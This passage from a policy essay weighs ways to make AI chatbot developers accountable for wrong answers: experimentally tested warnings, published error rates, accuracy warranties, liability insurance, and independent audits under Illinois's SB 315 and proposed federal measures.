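A court or legislature could decide that a warning counts in the developer's favor only if an experiment has shown that it changes what users do. This has a precedent in drug regulation, where companies that want to sell a prescription medicine over the counter often have to test whether ordinary people understand the label and use the medicine properly.

A large developer could easily run such a test. Suppose half of users follow a wrong answer when it carries no warning, and the developer hopes a warning will cut this to 40%. It would need about 390 people in each group, with one answer per person, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular chatbot has that many users about every second.

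The test would have to include correct answers, or a warning could pass by making people reject everything. It should also use people who have seen the warning for months. Otherwise a developer could test a dozen unfamiliar wordings on new users and publish only the one that worked. One of the 12 comparisons that Bo and colleagues made passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a developer could produce a similar result on purpose. Registering the test in advance with an outside laboratory would make this harder.

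Developers might respond by dropping warnings that earn no credit. That would do harm only if the warnings had helped someone, and the law could still penalize a failure to warn. The rule's main attraction is that a developer seeking legal protection would have to use a notice that makes people hesitate, and would lose some sales as a result. Its choice would be closer to the shampoo maker's than to the garage owner's.

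### Published error rates

If developers had to publish how often their systems are wrong in each main type of use, buyers could see how reliable the systems are, which they can't do now. The trans fat label was effective because a company could improve its number by improving the product, and the same is true of an error rate. A test of 1,000 questions measures a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is enough to tell a good system from a bad one.

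The food labels also show how companies might game the rules. If developers could report a rate below some level as "zero," they would have little reason to reduce it further. They might improve the kinds of answers that the test covers and neglect the rest, much as food makers changed additives more readily than calories. They could also test at an effort setting that most customers never use. Keeping the test questions secret and testing at ordinary settings would help with both problems. Voluntary reporting probably wouldn't help, because the developers with the worst numbers could decline to take part.

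A single rate can also mislead. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models did far better alone than when ordinary people used them. A label based on the model alone would have been accurate but almost useless to a patient. For public health questions, the test would need real users, which makes it slower and more expensive. Even so, an imperfect rate for "drug interactions" is far more informative than a warning that any answer could be wrong.

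### Warranties and indemnities

A developer can promise to pay when its AI is wrong, instead of publishing a number. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* proposes requiring developers to give real warranties on matters such as accuracy, reliability and safety, because they won't do so voluntarily.

Microsoft made one such promise voluntarily. In 2023 it said that if copyright owners sued its business customers over output from its Copilot products, it would defend the customers and pay any resulting judgment, provided they had used the built-in filters. Economists would call this a commitment device. Customers can't inspect the filters, but they can see that Microsoft will lose money if the filters fail. The same promise would cost a rival with worse filters more to keep.

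An accuracy warranty could work similarly. Suppose a developer pays $100 for each wrong answer that a customer reports. Raising reliability from 85% to 95% prevents 10 errors per 100 answers, which saves up to $1,000. If the improvement costs $600 for the same 100 answers, it pays for itself when customers report at least 60% of errors. If they report only half, the developer would save $500, less than the improvement costs, and so leaves the system as it is. Warranties therefore suit work where customers are likely to notice errors, such as computer code that fails or an invoice with the wrong total.

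Developers can more easily promise to cover copyright claims than wrong answers, because a lawsuit is a clear event that the customer can't easily invent. Someone offered $100 per wrong answer would soon find ways to produce wrong answers. Capping payments, covering only approved types of question and having an independent judge decide what counts as an error would limit this, but each would also give the developer a way to avoid paying.

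Making promises enforceable can lead companies to promise less. The AI LEAD Act would treat any "material, positive statement" about a product as an express warranty, so a developer might replace a claim about accuracy with a slogan about getting things done. Stanford's proposal would prevent that by requiring developers to give the warranties. A regulator would then have to decide how accurate a general-purpose chatbot must be, and if it chose a low figure, developers could cite that as the accepted standard.

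### Insurance

An insurer that pays for AI errors has a reason to charge more to cover unreliable systems, and it can afford to hire experts, which most customers can't. But many insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI dated January 2026. If an insurer adds one to a business's liability policy, the policy no longer covers the harms listed in the exclusion.

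Insurance exclusions for AI errors could help a little. A hospital or law firm that can't insure against these errors will press the developer for a warranty or buy a system with a better record. But exclusions also do harm, since a small uninsured company may have no money to compensate someone it injures.

Insurance strengthens whatever incentive the law already provides, even a bad one. The system described earlier makes 15 errors per hundred answers, each causing $100 of harm, so under full liability an insurer expects to pay $1,500. Raising reliability to 95% cuts that to $500, while a disclaimer that removes 80% of the developer's liability cuts it to $300. The insurer should therefore offer a bigger discount for the disclaimer, although it may prevent no errors. The premium rewards reliability only when courts let weak disclaimers remove little liability.

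The largest developers may not buy much insurance, because they can pay most claims themselves. Insurers' experts and discounts therefore matter less to them than the liability rule.

### Independent audits

Audits can be required before anyone is hurt. Under SB 315, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent party to check its compliance every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as January 1, 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies describe how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

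The federal government may bring in external safety audits sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills in Congress would also rely on independent organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the Illinois law sets standards for auditors' expertise and financial conflicts. The audits may still be undemanding, because an audit of compliance can confirm that a developer kept its promises even if it promised very little. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's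 attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to an audit.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a framework that relies on private assessors, notes that an auditing industry would have to be built from nothing. Government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. The institute also argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties consequences.

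Illinois's auditors will look for catastrophic risks, so a company could pass every year while its chatbot misstated drug doses. The same auditors could also check for ordinary errors, without a new kind of institution. They could check a developer's published error rates, rerun the tests of its warnings and confirm that it fixes the mistakes users report. This would be much easier to do well than testing whether a chatbot helps with weapons, because an auditor can look up the correct dose.
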